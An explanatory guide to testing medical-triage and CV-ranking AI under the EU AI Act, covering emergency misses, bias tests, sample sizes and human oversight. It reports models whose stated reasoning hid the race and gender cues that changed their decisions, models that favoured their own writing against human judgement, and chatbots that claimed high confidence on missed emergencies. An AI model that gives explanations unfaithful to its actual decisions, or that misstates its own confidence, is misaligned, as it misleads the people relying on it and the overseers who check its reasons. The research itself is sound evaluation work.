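A successful trial of this kind is only a step towards use with patients. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that good results on written cases don't establish safety in real care. Researchers have started testing in clinics, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports one such study in primary care. A feasibility study mainly shows whether a larger trial is practical, and is usually too small to detect rare harm.

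### Simulated patients

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model to simulate a patient. They give it a description of the symptoms and have it talk to the chatbot. A company can run thousands of these conversations overnight, and unlike a scripted benchmark, they show whether the chatbot asks useful questions.

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Both figures are well above those for real users. The simulated patients also varied too little in their choices. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

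The simulations did not predict which scenarios would cause trouble either. Their results were unrelated to those of real users for naming conditions, and only weakly related for the level of care. Exam questions on the same conditions did not predict users' results any better. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on them while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient with crushing chest pain to rest, the provider has found an error to fix. But the provider shouldn't put an accuracy figure from simulations into the instructions as if it came from tests with real users.

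### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

In January 2026, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York tested it on 60 written cases (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The product ran on gpt-5-mini. Doctors had written 30 scenarios, each in two versions, with and without findings such as laboratory results. The researchers varied each case in 16 ways, for example by adding a friend who said it was nothing serious, and collected 960 responses.

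In a test, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department. It recommended the 24-to-48-hour option in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. It also overestimated the urgency in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, though it never recommended an emergency department for those cases.

The widely shared 52% figure comes from only four cases covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 28 of 32 asthma responses and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses. In a separate test on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it missed none in 128 responses. Combining all six conditions gives a miss rate of 17%. Neither rate estimates how often ChatGPT Health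 misses emergencies in general, because the researchers chose which conditions to include.

In one response about asthma, ChatGPT Health correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but then played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A test of medical knowledge might have given the response credit for recognising the sign.

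Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested 14 cases of people with suicidal thoughts, and a banner with a crisis line appeared in only four. For one patient, who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms and history, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study didn't reflect how health conversations usually unfold and was "a misleading reflection" of the product's "performance in real-world scenarios". The prompt did require a one-letter answer and allowed no follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues counter that real users give less complete information than the test cases did, so the product is unlikely to do better with real users. The Oxford trial supports them on that point.

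Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format matters. They gave the original cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the wording and the form of the answer. For the four emergency cases, the results were:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Missed emergencies |
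|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's style | One of four letters | 21% |

The free-text misses were less serious than they appear in the table. For possible ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, see someone the same day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high. The graders counted this as the 24-to-48-hour option. In 60% of all free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, but the test ended before the patient could reply. The doctor who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed that the asthma case was clearly an emergency.

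OpenAI's objection to the format therefore has some merit. But the most natural combination of conditions in the table had the most misses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested other models, not ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show that the product is safe. The missing crisis banners are harder to blame on the format, because the banner is a product feature, not one of the four letters. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers before it decides, which would address OpenAI's objection without relying on a simulated patient.

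The product has changed since then. OpenAI later announced "Health in ChatGPT" (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026), and the researchers plan to test updated versions (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026).

### Results for newer models

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Lung specialists judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8% of the 50 questions that described emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

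Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from October, covers the most recent models. Each model read a GP's summary of a synthetic patient and decided whether to flag a dangerous condition. A miss was counted when the model flagged nothing dangerous in a patient who needed more than routine care, and a false alarm when it flagged a danger in a patient who didn't.

| Model | Misses | False alarms |
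|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The newest models raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but missed about as many dangerous conditions. The smallest model missed almost half of the dangerous conditions, which should worry anyone planning to build a medical product on a small open model to save on running costs.

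The benchmark probably makes the models look safer than they are. Cortico, which sells clinical software, left out patients whose correct label it couldn't establish. In an earlier check, the models gave unsafe answers more often for such patients. AI reviewers, including some of the ranked models, also produced the reference answers that Cortico used to check its labels. All these results for 2026 models come from written cases, so they don't show whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed.

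A provider still has to decide whether a miss rate of 2% is acceptable. Cortico counts a miss as seven times as bad as a false alarm, based on the rates considered tolerable in the triage literature, about 5% for misses and 35% for false alarms. The best models would meet both limits on its benchmark. However, Cortico calls the ratio provisional, and a patient alone at home has no nurse or doctor to notice a miss.

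A better justification would compare the product with what its users would otherwise do. For a symptom checker, that means comparing its users with a control group using a search engine, as in the Oxford trial. If the chatbot's users miss more emergencies than the control group, a low error rate in written cases is a poor justification for release. The provider should also set separate limits for different kinds of error, because a good average could hide a suicide warning that always fails.

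Testing can't rely on the model to identify its own doubtful answers. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 psychiatric emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time.

### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare error

Suppose a provider wants to show that its chatbot gives seriously dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

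(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 cases without a serious error, the provider can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious errors is below about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. One error raises the requirement to about 4,750 cases, and two raise it to about 6,300.

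Even a good chatbot can fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. A provider should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few errors. It has to fix the number of cases in advance, because a provider that keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually pass by luck.

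The provider also has to specify whether it is counting errors per conversation or per emergency. Suppose one conversation in 50 involves an emergency and the chatbot misses 2% of emergencies. It then misses an emergency in 1 of every 2,500 conversations, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 conversations. But its miss rate is 20 times higher than a limit of 1 in 1,000 emergencies would allow. The second limit is much more informative about safety. To test it, the provider needs 3,000 emergencies, and routine questions, such as those about hay fever, don't count toward that number.

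Varied wording raises the number of tests further. Patients describe the same illness in many ways, and Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse when they changed details that shouldn't have affected the advice. So a provider has to test several versions of each case. But ten versions of one asthma attack don't count as ten independent cases, because a model that gets one version right will probably get most of the others right.

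Wu and colleagues used 11 versions of each of their 100 cases, and the results for versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. The usual formula divides the number of tests by 1 + (versions − 1) × correlation, so their 1,100 tests are equivalent to only about 116 to 183 independent cases. If none of the tests found an error, the upper limit on the error rate would be roughly 2%, not the 0.3% that 1,100 independent cases would give. With the same correlation, matching 3,000 independent cases would take 18,000 to 28,500 tests on about 1,600 to 2,600 different patients. Rare, severe errors may correlate more or less strongly, so the provider should measure the correlation in its own results.

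Testing needs repeated runs because a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next day. When Xiao and colleagues asked every question twice, ChatGPT-5.5 gave consistent clinical advice on 94% of questions and Grok 4.1 on about 85%. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice on a particular case one time in ten, a single run will usually miss the problem, and the provider would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeated runs show how reliable the chatbot is on one case, but they don't replace testing on new patients' cases.

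Grading 3,000 answers at five minutes each would take a doctor 250 hours, so most companies will want to automate part of the work. If a grader misses a tenth of the dangerous answers, the requirement rises from 3,000 clean cases to about 3,300. The provider can estimate the grader's miss rate by having doctors check a sample that includes known errors.

Model updates can make this calculation out of date, because the 3,000 clean cases, like tests run before fine-tuning, are evidence only about the version that answered them. A provider whose model is updated every three months would need four rounds of testing a year. It can reuse its cases as long as nobody has trained the model on them. When Wu and colleagues deliberately trained a model on their public cases, it scored almost perfectly on those but not on the ones they had kept private. A medical provider should therefore keep its test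 cases secret, even from the company that supplies its model.

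## Testing a hiring model for bias before release

There is rarely a correct ranking of applicants to check a CV ranker against, so the provider tests for bias by comparing how the tool treats different people. The provider can change one detail in a CV and see whether the result changes, or compare how often the tool selects applicants from different groups. A tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

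### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also suit the people and the setting the tool is meant for. A provider that tests its ranker only on American CVs, for example, learns little about how it handles Polish ones.

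The article emphasizes cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a provider retrains its ranker every year on the latest shortlists. If the first version shortlisted few women over 50, the second is trained on data in which they rarely succeed.

A company that has only written a prompt template can't examine the training data of the underlying model, which is probably where any bias comes from. Even if Article 10 covers only the company's test data, examining that data isn't enough. Someone has to run the ranker on the test CVs to find out whether it is biased, even if the CVs are perfectly balanced.

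The company therefore has to look for bias in the output. It can also ask for the developer's bias tests, but those cover the model alone, and a different prompt can change the result a great deal. As with errors in medical advice, the company has to set its own limit for bias in advance.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare groups, a company has to know who belongs to which. Sex and age are ordinary personal data. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are among the *special categories* that the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing. The EU AI Act's Article 4a, which the AI Omnibus added, lets the provider of a high-risk system use them where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must meet six conditions:

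- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
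- its records explain why it needed the data.

The Commission had proposed a looser test than strict necessity. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked to keep the strict test, the National Law Review reported, and the legislators restored it, according to Cooley. The legislators also extended the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, but did not require any of them to look for bias. The European Parliament and Council explain that a deployer's actions can also cause bias. The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare before the high-risk rules start.

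The rule against sharing makes testing difficult because the provider of a CV ranker has no applicants of its own, and the employers who do can't pass on ethnicity data they process under Article 4a. An outside auditor may face the same obstacle. The employer could run the comparison itself and send the provider only the totals. Ethnicity guessed from surnames would probably count as sensitive data under the same rules, and many of the guesses would be wrong.

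The first condition also means that a provider should start testing with invented applicants, who have no privacy to protect, and use real people's data only for what it can't test with invented ones.

### Changing one detail in the same CV

In a *paired test*, the provider makes two copies of a CV that differ in one signal, usually the name, and runs both through the finished tool. Researchers have long tested human employers this way by sending them fictitious applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often.

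Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted that experiment for 14 language models. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level job postings in the United States, gave one profile in each pair a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one, and asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. Those pairs reveal nothing about which name it prefers. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it chose the White candidate 953 times and the Black candidate 443 times:

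(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

If the name made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. Chance would typically make them differ by about √1,396 ≈ 37, which is called the *standard error* of the difference. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously from about two standard errors. The difference here is 510, or nearly 14 standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

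Pairing reduces the sample needed because the two candidates have the same qualifications. If the tool selects only one of the two candidates in 6% of pairs, a gap of two percentage points in selection rates reaches two standard errors with about 600 pairs. With separate groups of applicants and selection rates near 30%, the same gap would need about 4,200 people in each group. A provider needs a larger sample in either case to be fairly sure of detecting such a gap.

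The result still depends on the signals the provider chooses. A name can also suggest social class or age, and a model may react to how common it is, so each group needs many names. A third copy of the CV, with no name, also helps, because a gap between two names doesn't show whether the tool marked one candidate up or the other down. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored named CVs below the nameless version and others scored them above it.

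More comparisons also produce more false alarms. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each CV, for two genders and six ethnic groups. A provider that compared every version with every other would make 66 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level about three would suggest bias by chance. The provider should decide in advance which comparisons matter, or require stronger evidence for each.

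A paired test on names also misses bias that comes from other parts of the CV. A ranker that marks down career breaks treats Anna and Adam the same if both took two years off. But more women than men take such breaks, so the tool still puts women at a disadvantage. The provider can test for this by changing the career breaks instead of the name, but only if it has thought to check for them.

### Comparing selection rates

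A *group test* compares how often the tool selects real applicants from different groups, so it can catch such effects without anyone having to guess the cause. If a ranker shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the *impact ratio* is the lower rate divided by the higher one, 24 / 30 = 0.80.

How much this proves depends on the number of applicants. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the standard error of the gap is:

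√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020

The six-point gap is about three standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large in roughly one of every 400 tests. With only 100 men and 100 women, the standard error rises to 6.3 points, so the same gap is about one standard error and can't be distinguished from chance. The true difference could then plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in women's favour to 18 points in men's.

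The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the American *four-fifths rule*. Federal agencies have generally treated a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The rule depends only on the ratio, so the ranker in the example just passes with either 100 or 1,000 applicants per group, even though the larger sample gives strong evidence that it selects men more often.

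The result under this rule also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose the ranker's scores follow a bell curve and women's scores average a tenth of a standard deviation below men's. If the employer shortlists half the men, the impact ratio is 0.92. If it shortlists one man in 30, the same scores give a ratio just under 0.80. An employer that picks 20 people from 600 applications is about that selective. A provider should therefore test at the cut-offs its customers will use.

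Equal selection rates for men and women, and for Black and White applicants, can hide gaps between groups defined by both sex and race. Suppose a tool selects 36% of White men and Black women but only 24% of White women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, men and women both have a rate of 30%, and so do Black and White applicants. The impact ratios for sex and race are both 1.0, but Black men are selected at only two-thirds the rate of White men.

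A good ratio also doesn't show that the tool chose the right people. A ranker that picked names at random would pass if there were enough applicants. One that marked women down could also pass if the women who applied were better qualified on average. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either, because the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. The provider then has to find out which criteria cause the gap and whether the job requires them.

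The rule's official status is now in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal discrimination law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw them has gone to the White House for review. That law hasn't changed, and the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. New York City's audits also still include impact ratios. In the EU, neither the AI Act nor discrimination law treats 0.80 as a safe limit.

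### Which way the bias runs

The early experiments found much the same bias as studies of human employers. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They added 120 names to 554 CVs, compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest matches. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of their tests and female names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men's names did worse every time.

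The 85.1% figure is the share of statistical tests that favoured White names. It doesn't measure the size of White applicants' advantage, because with enough CVs even a tiny difference is significant in nearly every test.

Newer chat models often favour Black or female names instead. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured men by 1.9 points, but no model released since then significantly favoured White or male names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points for a small Llama model, and most favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender.

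Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutral. This is plausible, but their panel has only one model from 2023, so it can't establish a trend across generations. Either way, a preference for women is no safer legally, because EU law protects men from sex discrimination too.

### When the prompt becomes realistic

A model can also look fair in a simple test but become biased once the prompt resembles a real one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first tested models on CVs that differed only in race or gender signals, using prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found little or no bias. Marks works at Anthropic, whose Claude models were among those tested.

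The researchers then kept the instructions against discrimination in the prompt and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details came from Meta and the models had to answer yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. For the open model Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Across all the experiments, gaps reached 12 points, and wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

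To test whether the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the bias, Karvonen and Marks removed it. The bias remained about the same size. Asking the models to reason before answering made the bias disappear, but it came back when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The models' explanations did not help reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. A provider therefore cannot rule out bias by reading the ranker's justifications.

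Real hiring prompts usually contain a detailed job description, and most of the experiment's prompts didn't, so the 12-point figure may not apply to a particular product. Still, the experiment suggests that testing the bare model or a simplified prompt gives only weak evidence about a finished ranker. The provider of the CV ranker should test its actual template with several customers' job descriptions and company details, and repeat the test when a new customer's material differs greatly.

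### Why the experiments disagree

The two newest experiments are from November 2026. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 CVs and asked for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions of the CVs, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and found little or no bias based on names, including Indian surnames associated with caste.

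| Experiment | Models | What they had to do | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Match CVs to job descriptions | White names in most tests; female names in few |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 language models | Accept or reject one candidate | White and male names with the 2023 model; Black and female names, or nobody, with later ones |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open chat models | Accept or reject, with company details | Black and female candidates |
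| Keita and colleagues | Five language models | Estimate a salary | Men |
| Roy and colleagues | Four language models | Accept, score or rank | Little or no difference |

Some of the disagreement comes from the task. A model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them, so the results of Gao and Keita don't contradict each other. A provider whose product selects candidates and suggests salaries has to test it on both tasks. The studies also tested different models. The embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested came out around the same time as some chat models that favoured Black names, so release date alone can't explain the direction of the bias.

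The signals of gender also differ, because Keita and colleagues changed the candidates' descriptions as well as their names, titles and pronouns. A male version might describe a "technical lead" and the matching female version a "people manager", and an employer could reasonably pay those two people differently. When the researchers used the same description for both on 300 CVs, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some cases. Where they could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, so the headline figure overstates how much the models reacted to gender alone.

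The choice of names can reverse the result of a bias test. Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that were about five and a half times as common as the Black names, to reflect the American population. When they matched the names by frequency in a different way, the race favored in most of the tests could change. They also found more bias in shorter CVs, where the name makes up more of the text.

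The wording of job advertisements may also affect how a model assesses candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes research in which ChatGPT picked up the emphasis on leadership and technical skill in advertisements for male-dominated fields and repeated it when assessing candidates. The same model might therefore favour women for one vacancy and men for another, and an average over all vacancies would hide both biases.

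Finally, the format of the answer can create differences that have nothing to do with the applicant. When Roy and colleagues showed a model two CVs and asked it to choose one, the order strongly affected the choice. If a provider always puts the male version first, it can't tell a preference for men from a preference for the first CV, so it has to run each pair in both orders. For a tool that ranks a whole batch, the provider should also rerun the same CVs in a different order and check whether the shortlist changes.

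Roy and colleagues found little or no bias, which is encouraging, but their sample limits what the result can show. In a yes-or-no test with 210 pairs, if 6% got different answers, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.7 percentage points. Such a test would often miss a gap as large as GPT-3.5's. Their experiment may do better because it used scores, which are more sensitive than yes-or-no answers, but a report of "no significant bias" should always state how small a bias the test could have detected.

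### CVs written by the model that reads them

Applicants increasingly use chat assistants to write their CVs, and the assistant may run on the same model as the employer's ranker. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether sharing a model gives applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common and had several models write a new opening summary for each. A model then compared two summaries of the same person, one written by a human and one by the model itself, and chose the stronger.

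Most models preferred their own summaries. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the writing, the larger models' preference for their own summaries was 67% to 82%, where zero would mean no preference. Three of the models also tended to choose their own summary when human judges thought the other one was better. Results were mixed when models compared their own summaries with those of other models, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own.

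These percentages probably exaggerate the effect on a real shortlist, because the models received only the summaries and not the rest of the CV. In a more realistic simulation, the researchers had a model choose four CVs from a pool of ten, half with human summaries and half with its own. Across 24 occupations, the CVs with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Unlike a real pool, this one still contained two versions of each person's CV.

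Discrimination law doesn't directly cover this kind of bias, because people who write their own CVs aren't a protected group. It could still become indirect discrimination if, for example, older applicants used chat assistants less. A group test by age might reveal a gap but not its cause, because employers don't record which software applicants used. A paired test can isolate the cause by changing only who or what wrote the summary. The provider should repeat the paired test whenever it replaces the underlying model, because the new model may give the advantage to different applicants.

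### Reducing the bias

Removing names is the easiest remedy, but it only partly works. Karvonen and Marks took the names off CVs and added membership of a university's alumni network. The models they tested favoured candidates linked to historically Black universities such as Howard over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A provider can hide the university too, but languages, clubs and places of work give similar clues to a candidate's race, and some of them are real qualifications.

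Instructions not to discriminate are just as easy to add, but they failed in the realistic prompts. Instructions worked better against self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore who or what had written a CV. Separately, they had a model vote with smaller ones that were worse at recognising their own writing. These methods reduced the preference for a model's own summaries by 17% to 63%, depending on the model. Voting requires paying for several models to read every application.

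The most reliable method in Karvonen and Marks's experiment changes the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about Black and White people and took the difference as a direction, *u*, that tracks race. They then moved every activation *v* to the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups along that direction:

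*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *v* · *u* measures how far the activation lies along the race direction. If the average is 4 for one group and 2 for the other, the formula gives every CV the midpoint value, 3. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart, while the rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did the same for gender.

This brought the bias below 2.5 points in every setting they tested, and usually below 1. It also reduced the bias from university membership, even though the researchers had found the direction in a separate set of artificial examples. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The experiment covered only race (Black and White candidates) and gender (men and women). A provider would have to find and test separate directions for age or disability.

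The method requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could use it only on open-weight models. A company that uses a commercial model through an API can't apply it, and would have to ask the developer to do so or switch to an open-weight model. For a hiring tool, this is a serious reason to choose an open-weight model, though the company would then have to maintain the fix itself.

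A company that stays with the API can still change what it asks the model to do. Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. Scoring each CV separately also avoids the order effect of direct comparisons. After any change, the company has to rerun the bias tests and check that the ranker still places better-qualified candidates higher. It can't rely on recruiters to correct the remaining bias, because they often follow biased advice.

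### The same test in medicine

A medical provider can use the paired method by keeping the symptoms the same and changing the description of the patient. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes how Omar and colleagues tested nine models this way. They presented each of 1,000 emergency department cases with 32 different patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

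The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients described as high-income, and no further tests more often for those described as low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, without a clinical reason.

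*New model, old risks* repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found that the problem remained. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening every time, while GPT-4o recommended it 41% to 73% of the time for comparable groups.

Giving the model medical sources to cite doesn't seem to be enough either. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the method to the clinical tool OpenEvidence. The tool's advice on urgency, tests and treatment stayed consistent, but it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about homeless patients and 9% of responses when the case gave no background, a gap that an overall score would have hidden.

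Differences in a model's output are harder to interpret in medicine than in hiring. A person's name doesn't affect how well they do a job, but homelessness can affect a patient's health and the care they need. Some extra screening of homeless patients may therefore be justified, but recommending it for nearly all of them, whatever their complaint, looks more like stereotyping. Before running the test, the provider should have doctors specify which patient details may change which advice, and why. Otherwise, the provider can explain away almost any difference afterwards as good medicine.

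## What human oversight requires, and how well it works

No test finds every error before release, so the AI Act also requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. This works only if a recruiter or doctor notices when the system is wrong and does something about it. In experiments, people often followed bad advice, and in Kenyan clinics they also ignored much sound advice.

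### What the provider has to build

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context of use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and leaves others for the deployer to carry out.

The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Act doesn't prescribe particular features, but these would be reasonable ones for a CV ranker and for software that suggests diagnoses to doctors:

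| The overseer must be able to | CV ranker | Diagnostic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | A list of the jobs and languages the provider tested; a running count of selection rates by sex and age | A warning when a patient differs from those in the tests |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Some low-ranked CVs mixed in with the shortlist, without scores | A field for the doctor's own diagnosis, which opens before the suggestions do |
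| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 82 is not an 82% chance of doing the job well | Several possible diagnoses, each with the findings for and against it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button to move any applicant up the list | A way to dismiss a suggestion without filling in a form |
| Intervene or stop the system | A switch back to an unsorted list, which also holds any unsent rejections | A switch that turns off suggestions but leaves the patient's record open |

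The rule on automation bias requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. It doesn't expressly require the provider to show that overseers rely on it any less, so a provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes the division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric.

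The right to override also does little to help applicants whose CVs the recruiter never opens, which is another reason to include some low-ranked CVs with the shortlist.

Article 14's strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article has no such rule for hiring or medicine.

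### What the deployer has to add

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The deployer is still free to organise its own staff. For a CV ranker, the overseer should be someone who knows the job, has learned how the tool fails, and can override the ranking without asking a manager first.

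"Support" presumably includes time, although the article doesn't mention it. If an employer shortlists 20 of 600 applicants, reading the other 580 CVs at two minutes each would take more than 19 hours, so a recruiter given one afternoon couldn't check all the rejections.

According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, deployers often offer an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight, and assume that is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but a record of who reviewed which outputs, what training they had, how much time they were given and how they did on test cases would be more useful.

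When a symptom checker is sold to patients, nobody has to assign an overseer, because a patient at home isn't a deployer. The provider has to rely on measures built into the product. The Oxford trial with members of the public suggests that patients are a poor substitute for trained reviewers.

The European Commission says it will add to its classification guidelines with guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. For now, there is little official guidance on how effective oversight has to be.

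### Following biased advice in hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. In the study, 528 people in the United States screened CVs for 16 occupations. Each scenario had five male candidates. Two White candidates and two who were Black, Asian or Hispanic had similarly good CVs, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

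They did this once without AI and three times with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied that of real language models. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. After exclusions, 1,526 scenarios remained for analysis.

Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants showed no significant preference for White or non-White candidates. With severely biased recommendations, they favoured the same group as the system about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. With moderately biased recommendations, their rate of preference matched the system's almost exactly. For example, when the system favoured White candidates for high-status jobs 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time.

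Distrusting the system didn't fully protect people from its influence. Among those who called the recommendations poor, the preference for White candidates in high-status jobs still fell by about 45 percentage points when the system strongly favoured the other group. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

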